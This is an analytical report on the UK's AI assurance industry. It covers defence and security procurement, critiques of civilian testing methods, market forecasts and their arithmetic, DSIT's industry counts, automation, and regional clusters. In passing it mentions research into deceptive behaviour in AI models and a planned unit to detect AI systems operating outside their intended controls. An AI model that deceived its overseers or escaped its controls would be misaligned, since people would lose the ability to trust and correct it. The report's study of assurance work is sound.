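Assurance is harder when the Ministry of Defence buys AI from outside, because it wants as much confidence in a supplier's system as in its own, and its teams may have to fill gaps in the supplier's evidence themselves. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a method for assuring such systems. It collects the evidence in a structured document called a system card, with sections on matters such as supply chain security. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the Defence AI Centre's handbook, tells suppliers that measurements of the model alone will not be enough.

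The Ministry also tells its teams to check whether foreign export controls could stop them from maintaining or modifying a system. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a guest article published by the industry body techUK in April 2026, went further and argued that a country controls an AI system only if it can independently evaluate it under real operating conditions. Its example was a dispute in February 2026, when the American military faced losing an Anthropic system that it had no independent way to evaluate. But the military also lacked an adequate substitute, which better testing would not have provided.

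### Whether civilian methods are strong enough for war

Some critics think the armed forces should not import the AI industry's methods at all. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of AI companies, made this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers in fields such as nuclear power must show that a system stays within an agreed limit on risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced such methods with vaguer ones, which lower the standard for military use. They want military AI to meet the established limits.

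If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

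*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) supports part of the criticism. It argues that enemy action and unexpected conditions can undermine a case for safety based on testing alone. But it finds that existing safety certification assumes that software behaviour is fixed, and does not account for the ways AI fails. The older standards therefore need new methods as well as stricter enforcement.

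The Ministry of Defence's directive, which predates Khlaaf and Myers West's paper, offers a partial answer. It tells teams to adopt civilian standards where possible and then add whatever military use requires. The ministry's existing standards for safety-related systems still apply, and teams must not use AI where the uncertainty about a system is too great. The American *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that strict requirements and fast adoption are compatible. It attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about what developers have to prove, and predicts that clear and consistent requirements will be the main way to speed it up.

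The Ministry also allows teams to argue that AI is no riskier than the person or machine it replaces. This is sensible if they know how often people make mistakes and the AI makes similar ones, but it may not. Analysts will overlook different vehicles, while drones running the same software may all overlook the same one, and an enemy who discovers this weakness can exploit it everywhere. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may also depart from it if they assess and manage the added risk, and in a war they would be under great pressure to do so. The critics are right that a civilian test result is insufficient for high-risk military uses, but their objection is much weaker for personnel software or stock control, which the directive also covers.

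### Who does the testing now

The most detailed account of British practice is *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a briefing paper by researchers at Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. It draws on published documents, focus groups and 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, all gathered between August and October 2025. The interviewees are anonymous and the sample is small, so the paper is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are. It gives no separate estimate of the size of the defence and security market.

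The intelligence agencies are the most advanced. They adopted AI early, when there were few outside testers to hire, and built up their own. One agency does nearly everything itself and buys tools only for certain specialist tasks. GCHQ has published the code of Bailo, its system for keeping records on AI models. Each model in Bailo gets a technical review and a policy review.

Defence is larger and more uneven. It has long experience of testing dangerous equipment, but interviewees described its AI assurance as "nascent", and several called outside help critical. QinetiQ, a British defence company, already tests and evaluates equipment at 16 Ministry sites under a long-term agreement. One official hoped that the government would set the thresholds for AI, contractors would test against them, and the government would check the results.

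Most police forces are at an early stage with AI, and forces differ in how much risk they will accept. But they have used outsiders for some important tests. Before expanding live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watch list, the police asked the National Physical Laboratory to measure its accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. For other purchases, police bodies often cannot describe their needs to the whole market because the operations are sensitive, so they go back to the same few companies that already have clearance. Some officials worry about becoming dependent on these companies.

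These differences complicate the case for security bodies as first customers. The most skilled agencies buy the least, and defence buys partly because it lacks skilled staff. If the Ministry succeeds in training its own people, it may need fewer outside testers. But it might also become a better customer, able to tell good work from bad, and it may still need outside help if the volume of AI to be tested grows faster than its staff.

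### What drives demand and what holds it back

Karner and colleagues found that security bodies want assurance because they are using more AI, JSP 936 requires evidence, and an error could kill someone or convict an innocent person. Senior officers also want to see through suppliers' marketing and to know what they are taking responsibility for. One interviewee said the forces have a process for taking huge risks on the battlefield, but added, "I don't know how we apply that to models."

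None of this requires an outside firm. Interviewees who favoured outsiders mentioned shortages of staff and money, and disliked letting suppliers judge their own products. Some expected outsiders to be cheaper, at least at first, because the government would not have to build its own test facilities. Other interviewees preferred existing internal processes, which one called "free resources". Staff time still costs money, but an official who already has a testing team may not see that cost in a project's budget.

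Would-be suppliers struggle to work out what to offer because they rarely see the data or learn how the forces will use a system, and official guidance is too general for them to know what counts as a pass. Interviewees also said that many assurance firms concentrate on frontier AI, while security bodies need a much wider range of systems tested. Short contracts make it risky to develop a tool, especially for a start-up that might have to give up the rights to it.

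Many of these buyers do not know which kind of assurance they need and, like civilian buyers, have no certification scheme to help them judge what a firm offers. Some regard assurance as box-ticking, or assume that someone has already checked what they buy. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in defence was also not due until 2027. Some officials distrust any process that takes place wholly "outside of Crown control".

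Drawing lessons from this for the rest of the economy, Karner and colleagues recommend that each sector define its own requirements and turn general principles into detailed benchmarks, that officials who buy assurance get training, and that accreditation bodies learn enough about a sector to judge the firms working in it. They also suggest partnerships lasting several years and a central office that could direct public bodies to suitable help. The advice is reasonable, but most of it comes from problems that defence and security have yet to solve. The best-supported lesson is that clear rules help. Interviewees said that JSP 936 had given them a common starting point, though they wanted more detail.

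### Whether defence research spending spreads

Supporters of military research cite jet engines, radar and the internet as products that went on to transform civilian life. These examples leave out the projects that led nowhere and cannot show what private firms would have invented with the same engineers. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tried to measure the general effect by asking whether private companies spend more or less of their own money on research when the government funds more of it.

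Their main dataset covers 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. A second follows French companies from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may fund industries that are already growing. The economists therefore used changes in defence budgets, which depend more on wars, elections and terrorist attacks than on how particular industries are doing. They assigned each industry a fixed share of any change in its country's total defence research spending. When American military research grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, aerospace was assigned a large part of the increase and textiles very little. If private research then rises more in the industries that depend on defence, the defence money probably caused the difference.

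In simplified form, they estimated

ln R = α ln S + other factors,

where R is an industry's private research spending and S is the government-funded research it received a year earlier. Their preferred value for α was 0.518, so 10% more public research leads to about 5% more private research. Moretti and colleagues reported an average of 5% to 6% when the study appeared in a journal in 2025. In American aerospace, they calculated that $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research, or about 64 cents for each dollar. They also found gains in productivity, although the corresponding estimates for French companies were imprecise.

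The study by Moretti and colleagues is good evidence that defence research does not generally drive out private research. It is weaker evidence for an assurance industry, because it covers research and most of what a tester sells to the Ministry is a service. In a £2.5 million competition for drone software, too, most of the money buys the software to be tested, and only a small part pays for better ways of testing.

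The estimate also relates percentage changes, so its value in pounds depends on how much private research already exists. If companies in an industry spend half as much on research as the government does, an α of 0.518 means that an extra pound of public research spending brings in about 26p of private research spending. Assurance is a young industry, and DSIT says its companies have weak incentives to invest in new methods, so the extra private spending may be small at first.

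A shortage of specialists could further reduce the gains from defence spending. Moretti and colleagues explain that public money displaces private research when the supply of workers such as specialised engineers cannot grow to meet demand. In the industries they studied, this effect was too weak to cancel the gains. But the Ministry and its suppliers both report a lack of skilled people in AI assurance, so a defence contract may only draw testers away from other customers, such as banks.

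Some of the benefit also goes abroad, as one would expect when competitors can copy the methods. In the OECD data, more government research in one country raised private research in the same industry elsewhere. Moretti and colleagues did not compare defence research with other public research, and they caution that defence research may not be the most efficient way to encourage innovation.

### What a testing firm can take with it

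Secrecy, the usual objection to claims about spillovers, evidently does not prevent them altogether, since the estimates cover much secret defence research. It may still limit them more in AI testing than in aerospace, because data is such a large part of the product. The Ministry of Defence requires any model built with classified data to carry at least the same classification, and sometimes a higher one because of what the combined data might reveal. For example, a firm that has spent a year assembling classified pictures of enemy vehicles cannot show them to its next customer.

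Security clearance requirements keep some firms out of this work. Buyers may have to use cleared staff or List X companies, which are contractors the government has approved to hold classified material on their own premises. Established defence companies meet these requirements more easily than start-ups do, but they may be less interested in selling to hospitals.

The tests are often too specific to sell again. Civilian buyers are unlikely to want a test of whether a drone recognises a tank through smoke, for example. When the Ministry is the only buyer for a tool, it can insist on owning the rights, delay the order or change its mind, leaving the firm with nothing to offer anyone else.

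General methods and people transfer to other work more easily. A tester who has learned to find the conditions in which image software fails can use that skill on medical scans or self-driving cars, and other organisations can use Bailo to keep records of their own models. A company can also move between public customers, as Advai did. DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) reports that Advai had tested models for the Royal Navy and worked with the AI Safety Institute before the Ministry chose it for the arena. These customers all belong to the state, so Advai's record is not evidence that such work leads to private customers.

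Spillovers are most likely where a customer can publish a test's method and results, as happened with the police tests of facial recognition. Other forces and the public could read the report, and a company selling similar software to shops or airports could learn from it. Police forces and the less secret parts of defence are therefore more promising first customers than the intelligence agencies, which do most of their own testing and can share the least.

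## Market forecasts and the share one country might win

Armed forces and police could keep some testing firms busy, but the economic case for a national industry depends on many more customers. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used a forecast of world spending to estimate that British firms could earn almost $24 billion of it a year by 2030. DSIT counted the firms already in Britain and projected their growth to 2035. The two estimates use different definitions of assurance and different measures of economic size, even though their results can look similar.

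### The $276 billion forecast

The world forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, an American investment firm. In its model, the market for AI assurance technology grows from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The annual growth rate is

(276 / 1.6)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 1.09,

or about 109%, so spending has to more than double every year for seven years.

The $276 billion total covers the whole category, from alignment techniques to risk-management software, and auditing tools are only one of its five areas. It would include a data centre's spending on tamper-proof cases for its chips and a social network's spending on software to moderate AI-generated pictures, though few people would call either purchase assurance. Many of the products do not exist yet, so there are no past sales from which to project demand for them.

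Developers may also do much of this work themselves. An AI company that invents its own alignment techniques makes its products safer without paying an outside firm. A forecaster who counts the need for alignment as a market will therefore overstate what a British start-up could sell.

Juniper gains if others expect the AI assurance market to boom. The certification company DNV, which put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund, describes it as "dedicated exclusively to invest in AI assurance". Juniper's holdings include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The forecast may still be right, but Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways reproduce its start and end points without the assumptions in between, so it needs checking against other forecasts.

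Juniper's forecast for assurance technology is large compared with forecasts of spending on AI itself. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion of spending on off-the-shelf governance software by 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. That implies about $226 billion for all AI software, which is less than Juniper expects the world to spend on assurance technology alone. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* reports a forecast that businesses will spend nearly $400 billion on AI systems in 2030, and about 2% of that amount on securing them. Juniper's figure would be 69% of the $400 billion. Juniper's category is broader, and total AI spending may exceed both forecasts, but it is still hard to believe that buyers will spend two-thirds as much on checking and protecting AI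 as on the AI itself.

The market's path so far can also be checked against Juniper's forecast, which requires spending to grow by an average of 109% a year until 2030. At that rate, spending would reach about $14.5 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2028. Gartner (2026), a technology research company, puts world spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner's category includes application security, controls on how staff use AI, and governance platforms, but leaves out alignment and secure chips, so differences in definition explain part of the gap. The growth rates are easier to compare. Gartner expects growth of 83% in 2026, 69% in 2027 and, by its totals, about 61% in 2028. These rates are very high, but they are falling and are all below Juniper's average.

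In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put spending on AI governance at $492 million for 2026. Six months later, Gartner put the "AI governance platforms" segment at $275 million for the same year. It may have defined the market differently or revised its estimate. Gartner expected the market to pass $1 billion by 2030. Forrester's forecast for governance software that year is about fifteen times as large.

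### What 8.5% of the market would be worth

To get from the world market to Britain's part of it, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways assumed that Britain would do as well in assurance technology as it had in cyber security in 2022, when they put its share at about 8.5%:

0.085 × $276 billion ≈ $23.5 billion.

They rounded this to "almost $24 billion", or £18 billion, and thought that Britain might win a much larger share.

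The 8.5% comes from dividing the revenue of Britain's cyber security sector by the size of the world market, using two separate pages from the data company Statista. If the British figure includes kinds of work that the world figure leaves out, the result overstates Britain's share. Cyber security is also an older industry, in which British companies have had decades to find customers. It is a reasonable guide to how Britain might do in security testing but a poor one for secure chips, and the wider calculation applies the same 8.5% to both.

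The choice of forecast affects the estimate far more than the choice of share. Raising Britain's share from 5% to 15% would triple the estimate, while replacing Juniper's forecast with Forrester's would divide it by seventeen. The table applies the same 8.5% share to each forecast. Gartner's forecast for securing AI stops in 2028, so the table extends it by two years at the growth rate for 2028.

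| Forecast | What it counts | World spending in 2030 | 8.5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | AI assurance technology | $276 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Gartner, extended | Securing AI | about $20 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf governance software | $15.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| ISE Magazine | Security for AI systems | nearly $8 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Gartner | AI governance platforms | over $1 billion | about $0.1 billion |

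The smaller forecasts mostly cover software, so they leave out the consultants and auditors who make up much of the British industry today. They also overlap, so adding them together would count some revenue twice. But a British industry with revenue of one or two billion dollars from these products would help the economy, and it is a much safer expectation than $24 billion.

### What DSIT counted

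DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the existing industry and published the results in November 2024. Frontier found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, with 12,572 workers and gross value added (GVA) of £1.01 billion. GVA is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from others.

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, and 33 are companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the GVA, a little over a third. DSIT says that specialists and AI developers together employ 96% of the workforce. The diversified firms and in-house adopters therefore have about 500 assurance workers between them, or two or three per firm on average. If those workers produce as much as the average worker in the industry,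 they add about £40 million, which leaves roughly £0.6 billion for the AI developers.

More than half of the "assurance industry" by value therefore seems to consist of companies that build AI. Some of them may test other companies' systems as well as their own. But for a buyer who wants an independent opinion of a product, the industry is much smaller than the headline figure, and DSIT acknowledged in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap also gives two different counts from the same 2024 analysis, over 524 companies in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in its introduction. The smaller count may leave out foreign companies with British offices, but the introduction does not explain it.

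DSIT took the count of 84 specialists as evidence of rapid growth, because a 2023 government study of the AI sector had found only 17. The earlier study surveyed AI companies in general, whereas Frontier Economics looked specifically for assurance suppliers. A dedicated search will usually find more firms even if no new ones have opened. Some of the increase is probably real, but the two counts cannot show how much.

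DSIT also reported that Britain's assurance market was larger relative to its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that Britain's industry is the largest. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so the United States could have an assurance industry seven times as big and still rank behind Britain on this measure. Foreign customers choosing a supplier will care more about price, reputation and range of services than about assurance's share of the supplier's national economy.

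The study suggests that the industry could sell more at home. DSIT estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the industry's current turnover. The top of this range is nearly five times the bottom, and the idea that demand exceeds supply came partly from people Frontier Economics interviewed. The estimate is therefore better evidence that unmet demand exists than of how much there is.

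### Why revenue and value added do not compare

Suppose an assurance firm charges a bank £100,000 to test a chatbot, and pays £20,000 for computing power and £10,000 to an outside law firm. The assurance firm's revenue is £100,000, but its GVA is £70,000, which has to cover wages and profit. The £10,000 counts towards the law firm's output. Adding up the two firms' revenue would count that £10,000 twice.

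In the British AI sector, revenue is much larger than value added. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimated revenue of £23.9 billion and gross value added (GVA) of £11.8 billion, or 49p of GVA for each pound of revenue. Two years earlier the figure was 35p. The ratio also varies by company size. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study*, the first in the series, gave 60p for large AI companies and 20p for medium-sized ones. Assurance may have a higher ratio than AI in general because much of it is skilled labour, but a small company with large computing bills could fall well below the average.

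Two of the best-known figures for the industry's future look almost identical. In its press release for Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's briefing, the Social Market Foundation said that British companies could earn "over £18 billion a year by 2030". In September 2025, DSIT said that the British assurance market could reach "over £18.8 billion GVA by 2035". People sometimes date the £18.8 billion to 2030, probably because they confuse the two figures. The Social Market Foundation's figure is revenue from a wide range of technologies, while DSIT's is value added by a narrower industry five years later.

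At the AI sector's 2024 ratio of GVA to revenue, £18 billion of revenue would produce about £9 billion of GVA, and £18.8 billion of GVA would require about £38 billion of revenue. DSIT's projection therefore implies the larger industry, though it allows more time. If the £18.8 billion were a forecast for 2030, the industry would have to grow by 63% a year from 2024.

### Two projections for 2035

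DSIT has published two projections. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that GVA would reach £6.53 billion in 2035 if the market kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. From £1.01 billion in 2024, that means

(6.53 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18.5% a year.

The same calculation for £18.8 billion gives growth of 30.5% a year. DSIT's £18.8 billion figure is conditional on Britain removing the barriers to widespread AI adoption.

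In the first projection, many of the present obstacles to assurance remain. Those that Frontier Economics lists include uncertainty, spillovers, quality that buyers cannot judge, and firms' failure to co-ordinate. The £6.53 billion is an estimate of what could happen without much help. In the foreword to the 2024 report, the minister writes that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken". Only growth beyond the projected trend could count as the result of policy, though a hurried reader could take the sentence to mean that government action would produce the £6.53 billion itself.

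Five years of growth in a very young industry is a weak basis for an eleven-year projection. The projection could be too high, because a firm that goes from two customers to four has doubled its business, and few firms can keep doing that. It could also be too low, because most of those five years came before companies began to use generative AI widely, and the trend may miss demand that has appeared since.

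The larger projection depends on overall AI adoption, which assurance can only partly influence. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning people buy more of it when they use more AI. Advocates also argue that people will use more AI if they can buy assurance. Both may be true, but the £18.8 billion illustrates only the first, so citing it as evidence that assurance increases adoption would be circular.

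The entire British AI sector had GVA of £11.8 billion in 2024. The larger projection for assurance alone in 2035, £18.8 billion, is about 60% higher. Assurance was equivalent to about 9% of the AI sector in 2024, and for £18.8 billion to be the same proportion in 2035, the sector would need GVA of about £220 billion. The sector's GVA doubled between 2023 and 2024, and a few more years like that would make the projection look modest. But reaching £220 billion would require average growth of over 30% a year for eleven years.

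DSIT also supported its optimism with a prediction that the British AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. In the same passage, it estimated that the world's AI industry was worth perhaps $184 billion in 2024. The British market would therefore have to grow to more than five times that size. Figures this far apart probably count different things, and the prediction adds little to the case.

### An ageing count

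A new count would help decide between these projections. If the industry has grown at 18.5% a year since 2024, its GVA should be about £1.4 billion in 2026; at 30.5%, it should be about £1.7 billion. The difference is large enough to measure, provided researchers use the same definitions as before.

No newer count appears to exist. DSIT was still using the figure of £1.01 billion in September 2025, and a January 2026 paper by researchers at Imperial College London cited the Frontier Economics study it comes from, which they dated to May 2024. The data are probably older than that, because Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, shows that Frontier Economics's contract ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. The official data on the industry are therefore nearly three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

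Studies of related industries cannot fill the gap. The number of firms in the AI sector as a whole grew by 58% and the number of workers by 33% between 2023 and 2024, but nobody knows whether assurance grew as fast. The government also commissioned DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, which uses different categories. A company that tests chatbots for security holes might belong in both that study and Frontier Economics's, so adding their totals could count it twice.

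The original contract cost £159,725. Repeating the exercise every year or two would cost little compared with the £11 million that DSIT promised for new assurance methods, and ministers could see whether the industry they are supporting is growing. The exercise would be even more useful if it separated companies that check other people's AI from companies that check their own.

### How automation could change the figures

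All these forecasts leave open how much of the work AI will do. Software can already run thousands of test questions through a chatbot, and AI agents can increasingly design the questions, look for weaknesses and draft the report. This automation would reduce assurance firms' cost per test, but the effect on their revenue depends on how many more tests customers buy when the price falls.

Economists describe this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls to a fraction p of its old level and ε stays constant, revenue changes by a factor of

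p^(1 − ε).

If automation halved the price of AI assurance, revenue would fall by 29% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 but rise by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI assurance, and it probably varies by type of customer. A company that needs one certificate to satisfy a regulator will not buy a second just because the price has fallen, but a hospital that now tests its X-ray software once might test it after every update if each test cost a few hundred pounds.

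Experience in cyber security suggests that high prices keep some customers away. DSIT's roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Faster and cheaper testing might bring customers like these into the market. Gartner argues that occasional audits are not enough for AI systems that keep changing, and expects customers to want software that monitors these systems continuously. That would greatly increase the amount of checking, but much of the money would go to software companies instead of auditors.

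Automation could also reduce the share of revenue that stays with the assurance firm. If an audit sells for £100,000 and £10,000 of that goes on computing, the firm's gross value added (GVA) is £90,000. If AI agents do most of the work, the price might fall to £40,000 while the bill for computing and access to an AI model rises to £15,000, leaving a GVA of £25,000. The firm would then have to sell two and a half times as many audits to maintain its revenue, and more than three and a half times as many to maintain its GVA. If the computing and the model come from abroad, the £15,000 leaves the British economy.

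The effect on jobs could be greater still. In 2024 each assurance worker produced about £80,000 of GVA. At that rate, the £6.53 billion projection implies about 81,000 jobs and the £18.8 billion projection about 234,000, compared with 86,139 in the entire British AI sector in 2024. But these estimates hold only if output per worker is the same in 2035 as in 2024. If AI doubles it, the larger projection implies 117,000 jobs, and if AI quadruples it, fewer than 60,000.

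Some assurance work will be hard to hand over to AI, such as persuading a vendor to release its records, judging whether the test data resemble a hospital's patients, and taking legal responsibility for the report. Customers may also be reluctant to use one AI system to assess another, especially if the same company made both. Experienced assessors could therefore keep their jobs while AI takes over junior work, such as running tests and checking documents, from which new assessors might otherwise learn the trade.

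## Jobs and growth outside the capital

Most of the British assurance industry's jobs in 2035 may be in London, however large the industry becomes. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways hoped that Bristol and Bath would share in the gains, and that investment in AI security tools there would support the West of England Combined Authority, a regional tier of local government, in its plan for a "Western powerhouse". Their hope depends on the idea of a cluster, a group of related firms that gain from being near each other.

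### How a cluster is supposed to form

Many clusters begin with an anchor institution, a large employer such as a university or an intelligence agency that located there for reasons unrelated to the cluster and is unlikely to leave. The anchor trains people in a rare skill. Some of them later leave to join a contractor or start a company, and they often stay in the area because their homes and families are there. Other companies then open offices nearby to hire from the same pool.

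The shared labour market sustains the cluster. A specialist will more readily accept a job in a town where five other employers want the same skill, because losing the job would not mean moving house. Employers can fill posts quickly, and people who change jobs bring ideas with them. Nearby customers also help, because a supplier who visits them every week learns early what they will need next. Each new firm makes the town a little more attractive to others, until rents and wages rise enough to put newcomers off.

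The same reasoning explains why most towns never get a cluster. A good tester who would move to a town with ten assurance firms may turn down a job in a town with two. A subsidy could in principle attract enough firms at once to make the cluster self-sustaining, and the state could then stop paying. But nobody knows beforehand how many firms are enough. If the subsidy attracts too few, the state has to keep paying or lose them.

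### Cheltenham and Bristol

Cyber security is the nearest precedent for assurance, and Cheltenham, in Gloucestershire, fits the theory well. GCHQ moved there in 1951, according to Plexal's *Cultivating an innovation community and inspirational collision moments with the Golden Valley*, and companies working on defence, intelligence and communications grew up around it. Bristol and Bath, about forty miles away, have universities and a long history of defence engineering. SETsquared's *Cyber Investment Report 2025* credits this background for the region's technical skill and habit of collaboration between companies, universities and public bodies. SETsquared, a partnership of six universities, helps researchers start companies and so supplies some of the spin-offs that the theory requires.

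DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) lists both areas among its hotspots. It found 5,374 offices belonging to 2,603 cyber security firms. Just over half of the offices are outside London and the South East, and the South West has 8%, or about 430.

Cyber security employment rose from 46,683 full-time equivalent jobs in 2020 to 69,589 in 2025, or by about 8% a year, according to DSIT data reported by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants. If these jobs were spread across regions in the same way as the industry's offices, the South West would have about 5,600.

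This method would give the North West about 6,300 cyber jobs, but *North West Cyber Security Ecosystem Mapping* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 12,000 for 2023. The two studies probably count different things, and the higher figure may include security staff who work for banks, universities or the government. Even so, a regional estimate based on the number of firms could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

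Cheltenham's borough council and the developer HBD now want to speed the process up with Golden Valley, a £1 billion campus planned beside GCHQ. Gloucestershire County Council's *Gloucestershire’s High Growth Sectors* forecasts that it will bring 12,000 new jobs, 3,700 homes and over a million square feet of commercial space. That would be almost as many jobs as the whole British assurance industry had in 2024, and about a sixth as many as cyber security has now. The jobs figure is a target set by people with an interest in the project. HBD's *Golden Valley sets course for next phase with advisory board unveiled*, issued in spring 2026, still described what the campus would become.

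Cheltenham is therefore good evidence that a security agency can support a cluster, but a poor guide to how quickly a government could create one. The cluster had about seventy years to grow around an employer with thousands of staff and no plans to leave. GCHQ also went there to do intelligence work, and a government seeking local growth might have chosen somewhere else.

### From cyber security to AI security

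Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's example works only if the firms around Bristol and Bath can move into AI security, find customers for it and hire more people locally as a result.

They are well placed to make the move. A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, already has much of the knowledge needed to attack a chatbot or an AI agent. About 13% of the cyber security firms whose services DSIT could identify, or roughly 320 firms across Britain, now offer AI security, assurance or governance. Some of them may have done little more than list these services on their websites.

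Finding customers nearby is harder. GCHQ is an excellent source of trained people, but it may buy little because the intelligence agencies do most of their own AI testing. The Ministry of Defence is a better prospect because it runs much of its equipment purchasing from Abbey Wood, on the edge of Bristol. Banks are the other obvious customers, but the largest are in London.

New work does not always mean new jobs for the area. Gloucestershire County Council says demand for people in digital and security roles still exceeds supply. If a new AI security company in Cheltenham hires ten testers from the cyber security company next door, employment in the town does not rise until somebody fills the ten vacancies. Training and housing may therefore matter as much to the area as investment in new tools.

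Cyber security is becoming a less encouraging precedent for job growth. In the latest year, the sector's gross value added grew by 17%, but employment grew by only 3%, the slowest rate since the government's figures began in 2018. The average cyber security team shrank from 31 people to 27. DSIT found that companies selling products accounted for most of the new jobs, while employment in services was flat. Most assurance work is a service, and AI can automate much of it, so a region could attract the industry and still gain fewer jobs than it expected.

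The cyber industry also grew without a substantial change in the regions' shares since the previous year, DSIT found. London and the South East still have 49% of the offices, so they get about half of the industry's growth.

Lancashire will be a more recent test of what a new anchor can do, because the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations, is setting up its headquarters at Samlesbury. The UK government's *Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis Report 2025* found that the North West attracted the largest share of outside investment in cyber security for the first time. One year's ranking is weak evidence, since a few large deals can decide it. Dedicated cyber security firms across the UK raised £184 million in only 47 deals in 2025.

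### Where assurance suppliers are

AI assurance is more concentrated in London than cyber security is. DSIT's 2024 market study gives each region's share of the 524 AI assurance suppliers. The table compares these shares with those for cyber security offices and shows how many of the 12,572 assurance workers each region would have if jobs were distributed in the same proportions as suppliers.

| Region | Share of assurance suppliers | Assurance jobs, if they followed firms | Share of cyber security offices |
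|---|---|---|---|
| London | 47–69% | 5,900–8,700 | 33% |
| South East | 5–12% | 630–1,500 | 16% |
| Scotland | 5–11% | 630–1,400 | 7% |
| North West | 2–12% | 250–1,500 | 9% |

For the North West, the range is about 250 jobs (0.02 × 12,572) to 1,500 jobs (0.12 × 12,572). Over seven million people live in the region, so even 1,500 jobs would hardly affect its employment rate. If the industry grew to the 81,000 jobs implied by the lower projection for 2035, and the regional shares stayed the same, the North West would have between 1,600 and 9,700 of them. A total of 9,700 jobs would be a useful industry for a city, but 1,600 would be roughly equivalent to the staff of one large hospital department in each of a few towns.

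DSIT did not explain why the ranges are so wide. One likely reason is that it studied four types of supplier, which may be spread differently across the regions. If 69% of one type were in London and 47% of another, a single range could cover both. Some of the groups are also small. Among the 84 specialist firms, one firm moving from Leeds to Manchester would add more than a percentage point to the North West's share.

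The choice of address can also make a large difference to regional counts. A company that does its testing in Manchester may have its registered office at its accountant's address in London. In the cyber security study, DSIT warns that registered addresses can be skewed towards London and the South East, so it also counts working offices. If the assurance study relied more on registered addresses, that difference in method explains part of the gap between the two industries.

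Jobs may be even more concentrated in London than firms are, because a large AI developer there could have more assurance staff than dozens of small consultancies elsewhere. But some people on a London company's payroll work from home in other regions. A survey asking firms where their staff work would settle the question more cheaply than refining these shares.

### Security and regions in the October Budget

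Until 2026 the government seldom connected AI security with regional growth. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) did so on 24 October 2026, promising to protect the country from hostile threats and to unlock the opportunities of AI "in every postcode". EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the total of the listed sums at £621 million, two-thirds of it for security. Four days later the Budget brought the total to over £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The additions included a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

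The clearest spending on assurance is an additional £120 million for AISI to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. But AISI is based in London, so most of the jobs this money creates will probably be there.

The most prominent regional items are an AI Centre of Excellence in Manchester and investment in chip design in Edinburgh. The Manchester centre belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre and will train cyber and AI specialists for the government, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Some may go on to test AI systems, and a few may later start companies in the city. That would help the assurance industry as the cluster theory predicts, but the centre's purpose is to supply the government with skilled staff.

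Chip design counts as assurance only under the wide definition in Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's briefing, which includes secure hardware. A chip that can prove which model it is running would be useful to an assessor, but one that only runs models faster would not. The package includes £18 million for an Advanced Chip Design Academy, but the Treasury justified the chip spending as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers and did not mention assurance.

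There is also £30 million for local AI partnerships with mayoral authorities, the regional bodies led by elected mayors. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that the partnerships will support local businesses and teach workers to use AI. This policy promotes AI adoption, which could increase demand for assurance. For example, a manufacturer in Bolton might buy an AI system and want it checked, but it might well hire a tester in London.

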